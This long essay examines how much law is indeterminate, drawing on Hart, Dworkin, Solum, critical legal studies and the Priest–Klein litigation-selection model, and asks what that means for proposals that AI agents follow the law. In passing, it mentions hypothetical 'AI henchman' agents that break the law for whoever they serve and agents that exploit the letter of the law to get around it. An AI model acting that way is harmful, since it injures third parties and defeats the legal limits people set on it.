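# How much law is indeterminate: easy cases, litigation selection and AI agents

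## What it means for law to be indeterminate, and why the share matters for AI agents

A legal question is indeterminate when the legal materials (constitutions, statutes, regulations, earlier decisions) and the accepted methods of reasoning from them do not yield a single answer. Lawyers and philosophers have disagreed about how common this is since at least the American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s. The dispute intensified again in the 1980s, when the critical legal studies movement made indeterminacy the starting point of its attack on the rule of law. It now matters in practice to people who want AI systems to obey the law.

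Walking a dog does not violate the antitrust laws, and no lawyer would argue otherwise. Solum (1987) gives this example in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* and observes that anyone can produce such cases without limit.

US fisheries law lets a federal agency put observers on fishing boats, but it does not say whether the agency may make the owners of herring boats pay the observers' wages. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the agency. The Supreme Court took the case, *Loper Bright*, and in 2024 used it to overrule *Chevron*, the doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The majority held that every statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find. Justice Elena Kagan dissented. As Showalter (2025) recounts, she argued that once the law has "run out" only a policy question is left, and courts have no authority to make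 policy. The judges therefore disagreed about whether a hard question of statutory meaning always has a legal answer, as well as about *Chevron* itself.

### Easy, hard, indeterminate, unpredictable

A case is easy if competent lawyers would agree that the law requires one result, and hard if they would reasonably disagree. A researcher could therefore find out whether a case is easy or hard by asking lawyers. But indeterminacy is a claim about the law itself, which no survey can establish directly.

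The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart equated hard cases with indeterminate ones. Showalter quotes his description of hard cases as "legally unregulated", with no decision either way dictated by law. Ronald Dworkin rejected that equation in *No right answer*. He imagines a statute that makes sacrilegious contracts invalid, and a contract signed on a Sunday in a community divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Dworkin thinks the question may well still have a right answer, and that questions without one may be much rarer than people suppose. If he is right, a question can divide the whole profession and be merely difficult. This matters in practice because more research or better reasoning can resolve a difficult question but not an indeterminate one.

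Solum makes the idea more exact by distinguishing all the results a judge could conceivably order from the subset that someone could reconcile with the legal materials.

- If the inner set has exactly one member, the law is determinate for that case.
- If the inner set is as large as the outer one, so that anything goes, the law is indeterminate in Solum's strict sense.
- If the law rules some results out but leaves more than one standing, it is underdeterminate.

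Solum thinks that even the hardest cases are only underdeterminate, because the law always rules out some outcomes, such as awarding the judgment to someone who is not a party. In the wider debate, "indeterminate" tends to mean anything short of determinate. This looser sense is the useful one for anyone who needs to know whether an act is lawful, since law that excludes many absurd rulings can still leave both "lawful" and "unlawful" open. The law can also underdetermine the result of a case when lawfulness is not in doubt. In a routine traffic case, the fine may vary within a range, but nobody doubts that the driver broke the law. Solum therefore reserves "hard" for cases where the judge's choice decides who wins or substantially affects some significant practical interest of the parties.

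Radical indeterminacy, which still has defenders, is the claim that all or nearly all legal questions are indeterminate. Pi, in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, offers two theorems meant to show that neither precedents nor statutes can limit the set of legally correct outcomes in any dispute, so any regularity in judges' decisions must have causes outside the law, such as economic rationality or social conditioning. Moderate indeterminacy is the claim that only some questions are indeterminate. One version, which Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) considers defensible, is that the law underdetermines the outcome of most litigated cases. But "some" can mean almost anything from a handful to a majority, so a moderate claim has little content until its author states what share is indeterminate and what it is a share of.

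Predictability is how confidently someone can forecast an outcome, whatever produces it, and it is separate from determinacy. The critical scholar Joseph Singer, whom Solum quotes, argued that decisions may be quite regular even when legal arguments don't determine them, because judges respond to their institutional setting, local custom and their own ideology. For example, a judge who sides with the landlord on every question the law leaves open is predictable. An outcome can also be hard to predict when the law is clear, because two witnesses contradict each other. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence of determinacy until someone has shown what the forecaster relied on, and a poor record may reflect only disputed facts.

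### Which questions to count

A legal question arises whenever law applies to an act, even if nobody disputes it. Hardly any of these questions reach a judge. The word "law" in "how much law is indeterminate" can refer to any of seven populations, each drawn largely from the one before.

| Population | What it contains | How a question drops out before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Acts to which law applies | Every purchase, journey, message and promise | Nobody suffers harm, or nobody objects |
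| Grievances | Acts by which someone feels wronged | The person puts up with it |
| Claims | Grievances that the person takes to the other side as a demand | The other side gives way, or the claimant gives up |
| Filed suits | Claims that the claimant takes to court | The parties settle, or the claimant withdraws |
| Judgments | Suits that a court decides, with or without a trial | The loser accepts the result |
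| Appeals | Judgments that a party asks a higher court to review | The parties stop there, or the top court declines to hear more |
| Top-court cases | Disputes that the highest court agrees to hear | |

A settlement is an agreement between the parties to end their dispute, usually for a payment and without a ruling on who was right. A trial is a hearing at which a judge or jury determines the facts and decides the case under the law. An appeal is a request for a higher court to correct an error in a decision, most often an error of law.

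The clarity of the law affects many of these exits. Legal Theory Lexicon points out that when the law fixes both the winner and the sum, the parties will usually prefer to settle and save the cost of litigating. According to Solum, the US Supreme Court mostly declines to review cases where existing rules give a determinate result. This is litigation selection, which the Priest–Klein model of 1984 describes mathematically. The selection is imperfect, though. Plaintiffs' lawyers file suits they are certain to win, and defendants fight them anyway to gain time. Some litigants are irrationally confident in a hopeless case. Plenty of people also drop a grievance because they are poor, busy or afraid, regardless of how clear the law is.

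The answer to how much law is indeterminate therefore differs for each row of the table. Most top-court cases could be indeterminate even if hardly any everyday acts are. A scholar who reads constitutional appeals and a solicitor who drafts leases may give different answers and both be accurate.

The widest population of cases is also a poor basis for measuring indeterminacy. If a "case" is any claim that some conduct breaks some rule, then smoking a cigarette is an easy case under the constitutional bar on third presidential terms, as is every other pairing of an act with an irrelevant law. Including all these pairings makes the indeterminate share uninformatively close to zero. Solum notes that empirical work has the opposite problem. Counts of cases leave out the easiest questions, because the law is so clear that nobody makes a case out of them. A more useful figure would be the indeterminate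 share of the questions a careful actor would stop to ask, but no court keeps a record of those questions.

### The proposal that AI agents follow the law

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing, buying, writing to people and running code. Any of these can be a crime or a civil wrong when a person does it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers build agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, even where breaking the law would serve whoever the agent works for. It calls an agent whose loyalty has no legal limit an "AI henchman". The paper is most concerned about henchmen in government, where legal immunities weaken the threat of a later lawsuit, and there it favours an evaluation before deployment with a minimum score for compliance. Scoring compliance requires agreed answers, so the share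 of legal questions that have them matters to the evaluation as well as to the agent.

In much of the earlier scholarship on law-abiding machines, programmers translated a small set of rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on the ability of current models to read statutes and cases in ordinary language. An agent could follow a much wider range of laws this way, but it would also have to deal with the vagueness that programmers previously had to remove by hand.

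Part of the article's case is a comparison between law and ethics. Developers can try to align an AI system, or make it behave within chosen constraints, with its user's intentions, with a set of moral values, or with the law. A system aligned only with its user's intentions could act as a henchman, while aligning it with moral values requires deciding whose values to use. The article argues that the law of a republic has a better claim to legitimacy than a company's choice of values. It also argues that law is easier to work with, because people largely agree on its authoritative sources, legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims, and there are established procedures for settling disputes about what the rules mean. The article grants that lawyers often disagree about the content of law and about proper legal reasoning, but maintains that legal propositions are still much easier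 to evaluate than ethical arguments.

That is plausible, but the article gives it little support. The footnote at that point cites an earlier part of the same article, on why AI agents will not obey the law by default. The claim is also only comparative, so law could leave a third of an agent's questions open and still be much clearer than ethics. A designer needs the absolute figure, which the article does not give. The article does acknowledge this gap in its research agenda, which includes the question of how an agent should decide whether an act is likely to be illegal, and separates law that is hard to discern from law that is genuinely indeterminate.

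In an earlier online exchange with Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, Cullen O'Keefe claimed that law is less indeterminate than people might think, and probably more definite than human values. His reasons were that law has readily available authoritative texts and its own mechanisms for resolving disputes. He guessed that, because parts of law are formal, an AI system could often be more certain that an act was illegal than that it was contrary to human values.

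Shah accepted that "human values" are a vaguer target than law but denied that they were the right comparison. He wanted an AI system to do what a particular person has in mind, without deceiving or manipulating that person. If a statute required exactly this of all AI systems, a system that obeyed that one statute would already be aligned in his sense, so obeying every law must be harder. He doubted that law's formality helps a modern system. Formality would have helped older programs that ran on explicit rules, but a model that understands language well enough to read a statute can also understand what people want. Shah found it easier to tell when he was acting against the wishes of someone he knew than when he was breaking the law.

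O'Keefe answered that real laws, unlike Shah's invented one, come with a huge body of interpretation and worked examples, and that skill in reading one law carries over to others. Shah replied that this makes law a large body of data to learn from, not a set of explicit instructions. Shah has the stronger argument on formality, given how models now read, but his objections mostly concern whether law is the best target for alignment. Neither estimated how often the law gives an answer.

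Later writers have treated the problem as open. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that an agent that follows the letter of the law will find ways around it, while one that follows the spirit must reason about purposes, which brings back the moral disagreement that the turn to law was meant to avoid. This dilemma is real where a law's purpose is disputed, but it is overstated as a general point, because the purpose of some laws, such as a speed limit outside a school, is clear without a theory of justice.

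*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) places whether and why AI agents should obey the law at the start of a new research field, legal alignment. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey that field in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, and the first open question they list is the ambiguous, inconsistent and contested nature of law. They reply that all instructions in natural language have this problem, including the documents that AI companies write for their own models, and that law at least has partial remedies in precedent, canons of interpretation and rules about who may change the rules. They also argue that law becomes more complete as courts resolve real disputes, which would mean that the reported cases that make law look uncertain also help reduce that uncertainty.

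### The argument in steps

Joined to the older point about litigation, O'Keefe's claim becomes an argument with seven steps.

1. Most of the evidence that law is indeterminate comes from litigated disputes, above all from published appeals.
2. Disputes with clear legal answers settle, lapse or never arise more often than disputes with unclear ones.
3. So indeterminate questions are more common among decided cases than among legal questions at large.
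4. Among legal questions at large, most are easy: competent lawyers would agree on the answer.
5. Lawyers agree on those answers because the legal materials settle them, and not merely because lawyers share a training and an outlook or can guess what judges will do.
6. The legal questions that an AI agent meets resemble legal questions at large more than they resemble litigated disputes.
7. Therefore an agent designed to follow the law will usually have a determinate answer to act on, and indeterminacy is no serious objection to designing one.

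Step 3 gives the direction of the selection effect but not its size. If nine in ten appeals depended on an open question, the share of open questions in all of law could still be one in a hundred or one in two, so step 4 needs its own evidence. Singer and Pi would both dispute step 5. Step 6 is the newest and least examined, because agents may do things that no person has done before, and litigants' decisions to sue or settle don't filter the questions agents face.

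The word "usually" in step 7 also needs care, because even rare exceptions add up when an agent is widely deployed. If one in a thousand legally significant actions raised an open question, an agent that took a million such actions would face a thousand open questions.

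## The philosophical argument from easy cases

Legal philosophers have mostly used examples, not counts, to defend the claim that many legal questions are easy. These examples were originally meant to refute the radical claim that no legal question has a settled answer, and one counterexample is enough to do that. Examples are much less useful for estimating how common easy cases are.

### Hart's core and penumbra

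H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account in 1958, using an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. A family car is plainly a vehicle, but people could argue about a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that general words have a core of settled applications, such as the car, and a penumbra of debatable ones. Careful drafting cannot remove the penumbra, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. Judges apply the rule in the core and must choose in the penumbra. This view is moderate indeterminacy, and Hart did not estimate the size of either part.

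Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, replied in the same year with the example of a truck that some local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the ban covers it. D'Amato (1991), in *Counterintuitive Consequences of "Plain Meaning"*, calls this the first and clearest example of a context that makes an unproblematic word problematic. Fuller's example shows that the meaning of a word can't settle a case without some regard to what the rule is for. But it doesn't make the ban's application doubtful when a motorist drives across the park to save two minutes. Hart's core is therefore better understood as a set of ordinary situations than as a set of objects that a word names. Solum likewise objects to critics who read Hart as saying that words have essences.

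### The claim that lawyers can justify any result

Critical legal scholars argued from within legal doctrine, often by pairing a rule with a counter-rule. Solum quotes an example from Duncan Kennedy about contracts. If the parties change a contract so that one of them owes more and gets nothing in return, the change is not binding. But a judge can enforce the harsher terms by finding that the parties silently cancelled the old contract and made a new one. The realist Felix Cohen had made the general point in 1931 that more than one rule always fits the past decisions, and that those rules lead to opposite results in the next case. Joseph Singer added that judges can move the line between a rule and its exceptions, or widen a standard until it displaces the rule.

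According to *Nine Takes on Indeterminacy, With Special Emphasis on the Criminal Law*, another critical scholar, Mark Kelman, suggested that even easy cases are indeterminate when examined closely, and made this persuasive by using cases he had not specially selected. But law professors take most of their cases from published appeals, so litigants and courts may well have already selected them.

Solum answered the radical claim by pointing out that the first paragraph of his article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal. If Vidal sued over it, the legal profession would accept only one outcome. Legal Theory Lexicon traces the argument's name to Frederick Schauer's *Easy Cases* (1985), which drew attention to the parts of the Constitution that hardly anyone litigates, such as the rule that each state has two senators. Ken Kress, writing in 1989, also thought easy cases were pervasive, and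 argued that the moderate indeterminacy that remains does not make courts' decisions illegitimate.

A critic can try to make any easy case hard by adding facts. Walking a dog is lawful, but a critic might add that the owner was jaywalking or that the dog fouled the pavement. Solum thinks a critic who needs these extra facts to create doubt has conceded that the law was clear without them.

Some critical scholars retreated to weaker claims. Mark Tushnet wrote that a reasonably skilled lawyer can reach any desired result "in any interesting case", and suggested that a case is interesting if some lawyer finds it worth pursuing. Solum objects that this is close to circular, since lawyers pursue some cases because the law is unclear, which is a form of litigation selection.

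Robert Gordon weakened the claim differently. He accepted that legal outcomes follow regular patterns and denied only that the rules make those patterns necessary, since a political shift could reverse them. Solum replies that the force of this argument depends on what kind of possibility Gordon means. In some logically possible world Solum's article violates the securities laws, but people don't need to plan for that possibility. How much a realistic political shift would unsettle the law depends on how many outcomes it would change, which neither Gordon nor Solum estimated.

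### Whether a 16-year-old can be president

The Constitution bars from the presidency anyone who has not "attained to the Age of thirty five Years". Schauer and those who agree with him regard this as among the easiest legal rules to apply. Comparing the candidate's date of birth with the relevant date is enough to show that a 16-year-old is ineligible.

One way to make the case hard is to appeal to the clause's purpose. Girardeau Spann argued that the clause may express a wider principle that only mature people should hold the office, so a court could admit a precocious 34-year-old. Gary Peller suggested that the number 35 may have signified a level of maturity to the framers, and that children who grow up with mass media reach that level sooner. Paulsen (1996), in *Is Bill Clinton unconstitutional?*, used the same kind of reasoning to raise the age, concluding tongue in cheek that after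 two centuries of change a president must now be at least 60. Critics can take these conflicting results as evidence that the text constrains interpreters very little, while Schauer's side can take them as the reason lawyers don't use this method on a number.

Solum replies that even if Spann is right, the clause still excludes a very immature 11-year-old, so the law constrains the answer. That concedes a good deal, because it would leave the 34-year-old's eligibility open. His reply to Peller is better. Barring a startling discovery about eighteenth-century English, the drafters did not use "thirty five Years" to mean a flexible standard of maturity. A judge might think such a standard is good policy, but that would be a reason to amend the clause rather than to read it that way.

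In his version, quoted in Futility Closet's *Extra Credit* (2013), Tushnet challenges the meaning of "age". A 16-year-old guru has followers who sincerely believe in reincarnation and say that, counting earlier lives, he is well over 35. They add that the president of the Senate would be establishing a religion by rejecting their definition, and that the courts would violate their freedom of religion by overturning a decision in the guru's favour. This argument is cleverer than the one about maturity because it uses other parts of the Constitution, but it is still weak, because governments count age from birth for pensions, schooling and driving licences, and nobody takes that as an official ruling on reincarnation.

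Whether the case is easy therefore depends on which arguments count. Schauer's side has to assume that lawyers share standards for dismissing an argument as unacceptable, even when someone can state it coherently, and that those standards are part of legal reasoning. D'Amato, who defended the opposite view of this clause in a 1990 article, has to assume more than that people can dispute it. Pannier (2000), in *D'Amato, Kripke, and Legal Indeterminacy*, sets out his general argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

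1. Either formalism is true or radical indeterminacy is. ("Formalism" here means any view that denies radical indeterminacy.)
2. If formalism is true, every word has a determinate core meaning that nobody can reasonably dispute.
3. It is false that every word has such a core.
4. So formalism is false, and radical indeterminacy is true.

The argument is valid, and the first premise is true by definition. The second overstates what formalism requires. A legal system can settle some cases as long as some general terms have some clear instances, even if a word like "awesome" has none. Pannier accepts the premise only in this weaker form. But the third premise must then be that no general term has any clear instance, which is far harder to defend.

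D'Amato bases his claim that even easy cases are indeterminate on the philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, which holds that no fact about how people have used a word so far settles how to apply it next. Pannier argues that this reasoning fails. Solum grants Kripke's paradox for the sake of argument but denies that it matters. It is logically possible, he says, that blue Mercedes cars are not "motor vehicles" on Tuesdays, but no driver will act differently at a red light because of that possibility.

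D'Amato also compares his method to Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every real number. Whatever rule a formalist names, D'Amato can invent a context in which its application is unclear. Even if he always succeeds, this shows only that every rule has at least one unclear application, whereas radical indeterminacy requires every application of every rule to be unclear. He tries to close the gap by arguing that if plain meaning sometimes fails, and nobody can say in advance exactly when, then every case is in doubt. That does not follow, since we can be sure that noon is not night without being able to say exactly when dusk becomes night.

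Part of the disagreement is also over the word "indeterminate". D'Amato says he means only that a listener can never be certain of having understood exactly what the speaker intended. Even a shopping list is indeterminate by that standard, and he accepts that people manage perfectly well with such communication.

### Cases that nobody troubles to contest

D'Amato's best evidence is a real dispute over a date, *United States v. Locke* (1985). A federal statute required holders of mining claims to file a notice each year "prior to December 31". When the Lockes asked about the deadline, a government office told them to file on or before December 31. They filed on that day and lost a claim that had produced several million dollars' worth of materials. The trial court ruled for them, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that nobody had offered a rational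 basis for leaving out the last day of the year. So judges can disagree even about a calendar date, but they did so here because the Lockes filed on the one day when the statute's wording conflicted with its apparent purpose, whereas a filing in June would have been an easy case.

D'Amato uses examples like this to object more generally that an "easy" case is just one that nobody wanted to take much trouble to contest. A motorist who faces a $25 fine for running a stop sign pays it. If a $250,000 injury claim depends on the same question, the motorist hires lawyers and fights. On this view, most questions stay out of court because the stakes are low, and the clarity of the law has little to do with it.

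He is right that silence doesn't prove clarity, so an undisputed act isn't necessarily an easy case. But his objection implies that people will find the law unclear whenever enough depends on it, and often they don't. The motorist with $250,000 at stake will dispute whether the car stopped, how fast the other driver was going and whether a tree hid the sign, but will hardly ever dispute that a stop sign means stop.

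Litigants with a reason to contest a clear rule tend to look for a different question to dispute. This happened even with the presidency at stake, when the age clause reached a federal appeals court in 2014. California had kept Peta Lindsay, aged 27, off its 2012 primary ballot. Her side argued that the state had no right to exclude her, not that 27 was old enough, and lost.

### Agreement that comes from a shared outlook

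Critics can also use Singer's distinction between predictable and determinate decisions to reply that lawyers may agree about easy cases only because they think alike, not because of the legal materials. John Hasnas developed this view in *The Myth of the Rule of Law* (1995), arguing that the law contains enough contradictory rules to support any conclusion, and that it looks stable because judges come from similar backgrounds and hold similar political beliefs.

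Solum, writing earlier in response to Singer, asked how this would work. One simple explanation of why results match rules is that judges read the rules and decide accordingly. The critic needs another cause that would produce the same match without depending on how judges read the rules. Judges might consciously ignore the law and rationalize their preferences afterwards, but it is hard to believe that they always do, especially in cases where they don't care who wins. The cause might instead be an unconscious process, or an interaction among many decisions that no judge intended. Solum found the idea of an unconscious process badly underdeveloped and had never seen anyone try to explain the match by such an interaction. His complaint was fair in 1987, but the lack of an explanation doesn't disprove the critic's claim.

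Clare Dalton, a critical scholar of contract law, traced indeterminacy to contradictions that run through all thought and culture. She saw that shared culture must then be indeterminate too, so it can't explain why lawyers so often predict results correctly. Hasnas avoids this problem because his explanation requires only ordinary political agreement among judges.

Judges' own accounts of their decisions don't settle whether the law constrained them. In *Mills v. Wyman* (1825), a Massachusetts court refused to enforce a father's promise to repay a stranger who had nursed his sick son, and left payment to the father's conscience. D'Amato's opponent Kenney Hegland took this as a case where the law overrode the judge's sympathies. D'Amato suspects that the judge was happy to rule for a man of means. Checking whether judges with opposed politics vote the same way would be more informative than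 reading one opinion.

Another question is where law ends and outlook begins. Tushnet said that expectations about easy cases are socially constructed and do not come from the words of the rules. Solum largely agrees, since he thinks that words do not fix their own application and that people apply them consistently only because a community reads them in the same way. More recently, Bradley and Siegel (2015) argue in *Constructed Constraint and the Constitutional Text* that constitutional practice often partly constructs the text itself, and Crowe argues in *Not-So-Easy Cases* that judges resolve easy cases by holistic intuition.

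A defender of easy cases can accept that lawyers agree because of shared habits, as long as these are habits of reading law. Counting age from birth and letting a later statute override an earlier one are accepted methods of legal reasoning, while sympathy for landlords is not. The president's age is a good example for the defender because no political preference explains why left-wing and right-wing lawyers give the same answer. If judges' sympathies and the rules both favour a landlord, agreement is much weaker evidence that the law settled the question.

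### Whether hard questions have answers

Brian Leiter, a philosopher who has done much to revive interest in the legal realists, holds that indeterminacy is concentrated in the cases that reach appeal, and he reads the realists as claiming no more than this.

In *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement* (2009), Leiter used this point against Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin had argued that judges can agree on all the facts, and on which statutes exist, and still disagree about what makes a statement of law true. In one of his examples, an heir murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, and the judges disagreed about whether he could inherit. Hart thought that law ultimately rests on conventions that officials share. Dworkin objected that, if Hart were right, judges who find that they share no convention on a question should conclude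 that there is no law on it. Instead, they go on arguing about what the law is.

Leiter replied that such disputes make up a tiny part of legal life, and that the judges in them may be mistaken or insincere when they say they are finding law. He argued that a theory of law should first account for the massive agreement everywhere else, and that Hart's does. His reply depends on these disputes being rare, which he asserts from general knowledge without measuring it. Their rarity is also a reason to give Dworkin's cases less weight in choosing a theory, but it doesn't show that he misdescribed them.

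*No Easy Cases?* points out that some critics of the distinction between easy and hard cases deny that any case is easy, while others, like Dworkin, deny that hard cases lack legal standards. Capps (2025) makes the most thorough recent argument of Dworkin's kind in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?* He concludes, tentatively, that vagueness, ambiguity, silence, contradiction and the other supposed sources of indeterminacy never leave a judge without a legally required outcome. He is more confident that his opponents have not worked through the philosophy their view depends on. Unlike Dworkin, he does not need moral principles to be part of the law. He accepts that law is a complex social practice.

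Capps requires the law both to fix an outcome and to guide the judge to it. Telling someone to guess which number a random generator picked fails this test, because there is a right answer but no way to work towards it. Telling someone to choose the number of squares that a full team of chess pieces occupies passes, because they can work out the answer from the rules of chess. Capps thinks a competent judge can always make at least a minimally educated guess in a close case. His thesis covers who wins, not the choice of remedy.

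Capps's main evidence is that authorities have punished judges who decided close questions by tossing a coin. He asks what would be legally wrong with that if the law had run out. The philosopher Joseph Raz suggested that when the law runs out, a judge must choose the morally best outcome. Capps answers that such a professional duty is itself a legal norm. If it directs the judge to an outcome, the law has not run out, and if it doesn't, it fails to explain why tossing a coin is legally wrong.

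But a duty can govern how a judge decides without determining the outcome. Litigants may be entitled to a reasoned decision even when the reasons could support either side. One of Capps's examples fits this explanation better than it fits his. A New York judge lost his career in the 1980s over a coin toss that he used to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail for a pickpocket, and few lawyers would say the law permitted only one of those sentences.

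Capps also observes that judges nearly always write as though the law led them to the result. D'Amato had already made the obvious reply that they could hardly say anything else.

If Capps is nevertheless right, hardly any legal questions are indeterminate. But a careful lawyer would still hesitate over just as many, and a person who needed an answer to one of these hard questions before acting would have only an educated guess.

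### Rules made from unusual cases

Selection may affect the law itself as well as scholars' impression of it. Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the common law, the law that courts build up through their decisions, because judges decide the case first and find the principle afterwards. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), Schauer questioned whether this is a merit. A court that announces a rule governs a whole class of future events, but it has only one set of facts in front of it. Those facts are vivid and the judge feels pressure to resolve them fairly, so the judge is prone to treat them as typical. If they are not, the rule will fit the rest of the class badly. Holmes worried about this only in great cases and hard cases, but Schauer thinks ordinary cases may have the same effect.

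Sherwin replied that judges also consult precedents and look for analogies, which widens their view beyond the parties in court. This helps keep one vivid case from swaying them, but it does less to correct for litigation selection. The precedents come from litigated disputes too, so a judge who reads a hundred of them still learns little about the transactions that went smoothly. A rule that results from this process may be clear, but if it treats ordinary people unfairly, courts will be tempted to add exceptions, which create new uncertainty. Kolt and colleagues offer the idea that litigation steadily fills the gaps in the law as a reason for optimism, but their argument should account for this added uncertainty.

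### Why examples do not give a percentage

The examples refute the radical claim. Critics can avoid this conclusion only by redefining "case", relying on possibilities that nobody acts on, or doubting language so generally that the doubt applies equally to their own articles. However, the examples show only that the determinate share of legal questions is above zero.

Listing more easy cases does not show that a larger proportion of law is determinate. The list could be extended endlessly, but so could a list of hard cases, by varying the facts near the edge of any vague standard, such as reasonable care. Since both lists are endless, comparing their lengths cannot tell us what proportion of cases are easy.

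Scholars who discuss how much law is indeterminate often count different things. Solum has maintained that the US Constitution contains only "a very few open-textured constitutional provisions". Dorf on Law's *Lost in the Construction Zone* (2017) accepts that virtually nobody disputes the clear clauses, but treats the extent of indeterminacy as an empirical question about the constitutional cases that reach the Supreme Court and other appellate courts. Both positions could be correct, because a few clauses, such as those on due process and equal protection, can generate a large share of the litigation while the clause on the president's age generates almost none.

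Solum concluded in 1987 that legal doctrine underdetermines the results of "many, but not all, actual cases". He thought careful study of the cases could establish how much flexibility judges have, although people would still disagree about how much flexibility is compatible with calling the law determinate. But the cases available for study are mostly those that parties chose not to settle, so anyone who counts them has to start by explaining how parties make that choice.

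## The Priest–Klein model and what follows from it

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives the best-known account of why some parties settle and others go to trial. Priest and Klein argued that parties settle most disputes whose outcome they can foresee, so the disputes left for trial tend to be close ones. Many readers remember the article for a bolder prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials whatever the legal standard. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee (2025) conclude that the first idea has lasted but the prediction has held up much less well. Neither idea is enough to work out how much law is indeterminate.

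### How the model works

Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, explain the mechanism with a road accident. A driver is liable if she exceeded the speed limit of 30 miles per hour. Both sides know the limit, but neither knows her exact speed. She remembers glancing at the speedometer and the injured person saw the car coming, so each can estimate her speed, usually to within 5 miles per hour.

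If she was really doing 50, she might think it was 45 and the plaintiff might think it was 55. Both estimates are far above the limit, so both sides expect her to lose and they can settle. If she was doing 30, she might think it was 25 and the plaintiff might think it was 35. Each side expects to win, so they probably won't settle.

The general model works in five steps.

1. Each dispute is a point y on a line, and points further to the right represent worse conduct by the defendant. The decision standard, y\*, is a fixed point on the same line. The plaintiff wins if y is at or above y\*, and loses otherwise. Both sides know where y\* is.
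2. Neither side observes y. The plaintiff's estimate is yp = y + εp and the defendant's is yd = y + εd. The errors εp and εd are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so σ measures how large the errors typically are.
3. Each side works out the probability that the plaintiff will win. The plaintiff puts it at Pp = Φ((yp − y\*)/σ) and the defendant at Pd = Φ((yd − y\*)/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.
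4. Let J be the damages at stake, Cp and Cd the two sides' costs of a trial, and Sp and Sd their costs of settling. The plaintiff expects a trial to bring in PpJ − Cp, and so will accept no settlement below PpJ − Cp + Sp. The defendant expects a trial to cost PdJ + Cd, and so will pay no more than PdJ + Cd − Sd.
5. If the plaintiff's minimum is above the defendant's maximum, no sum suits both and they go to trial. Writing C for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs together, this happens when

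Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

This inequality is called the Landes–Posner–Gould condition, after three scholars who developed it in the early 1970s. The right-hand side is the amount the parties together save by settling, as a fraction of the damages. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than this fraction.

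Suppose $90,000 is at stake, a trial costs each side $18,000 and settling costs each side $3,000. Then (C − S)/J is one third, the value Priest and Klein used in their simulations. Klerman and Lee use a numerical example to show how this threshold separates close disputes from clear ones. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate is one σ lower puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, just over a third. The plaintiff wants at least $30,000 to settle and the defendant will pay at most about $29,300, so they go to trial.

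If both estimates move two σ to the left, the two sides disagree about the facts as much as before, but the plaintiff now puts its chance of winning at only 2%, and the defendant puts that chance at 0.1%. A gap of about 2 points is far too small to cause a trial. The defendant would pay up to about $15,100 to avoid one, and the plaintiff would expect to lose money by going to court. Priest and Klein assumed that the plaintiff's threat to go to trial is always credible, though in real life such a plaintiff might have to give up.

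With these costs, a dispute exactly on the standard has a 22% chance of going to trial. The chance is about 15% for a dispute one σ away, 4% at two σ and 0.5% at three. In the model, close disputes are therefore more likely to reach trial, but parties still settle more than three quarters of the closest ones, often because both sides make similar errors or the plaintiff is the more pessimistic of the two.

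The selection also depends on trials costing more than settlements. If a trial cost no more than a settlement, the parties would go to trial whenever the plaintiff rated its chance of winning higher than the defendant did. That would happen half the time, however far the dispute was from the legal standard, so the disputes that reached trial would be a random sample.

Priest and Klein also assumed that the parties settle whenever some sum would suit both. Real negotiators sometimes hold out for a better deal until the talks fail, which is one way an easy case can end up in court.

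### From close cases to a 50% win rate

As σ falls, the disputes with any real chance of going to trial lie in a narrower band around y\*. If the band is narrow enough, about as many disputes lie just to the right of y\* as just to the left. Plaintiffs then win about half of all trials, even if they would have won only a tenth had every dispute been tried.

Priest and Klein supported this with graphs and simulations. A full proof came from Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*. Let z be a dispute's distance from the standard, measured in units of σ. Let π(z) be the chance that a dispute at that distance goes to trial, and let f describe how disputes are distributed along the line. The plaintiffs' win rate at trial is then

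W = ∫₀^∞ π(z) f(y\* + σz) dz ÷ ∫₋∞^∞ π(z) f(y\* + σz) dz

The top integral covers the trials that plaintiffs win, and the bottom one covers all trials. As σ shrinks towards zero, f(y\* + σz) approaches the constant f(y\*), which cancels. This leaves π(z), which is symmetric around zero when both sides have the same amount at stake, so the ratio is one half. The proof requires f to be bounded, and to be continuous and positive at the standard. When σ is zero there are no trials, so nobody can observe the limiting case.

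Lee and Klerman separate several claims that readers had run together under the name of the Priest–Klein hypothesis. Five of them matter here.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | True in the model and in nearly every rival model |
| Fifty-percent limit | As the parties' errors shrink towards zero, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% | True in the model if the stakes are equal, but not true in general |
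| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True in the model if errors are small, and otherwise only for some distributions of disputes |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | True in the model as errors approach zero |
| No inferences | The win rate at trial reveals nothing about the legal standard | False |

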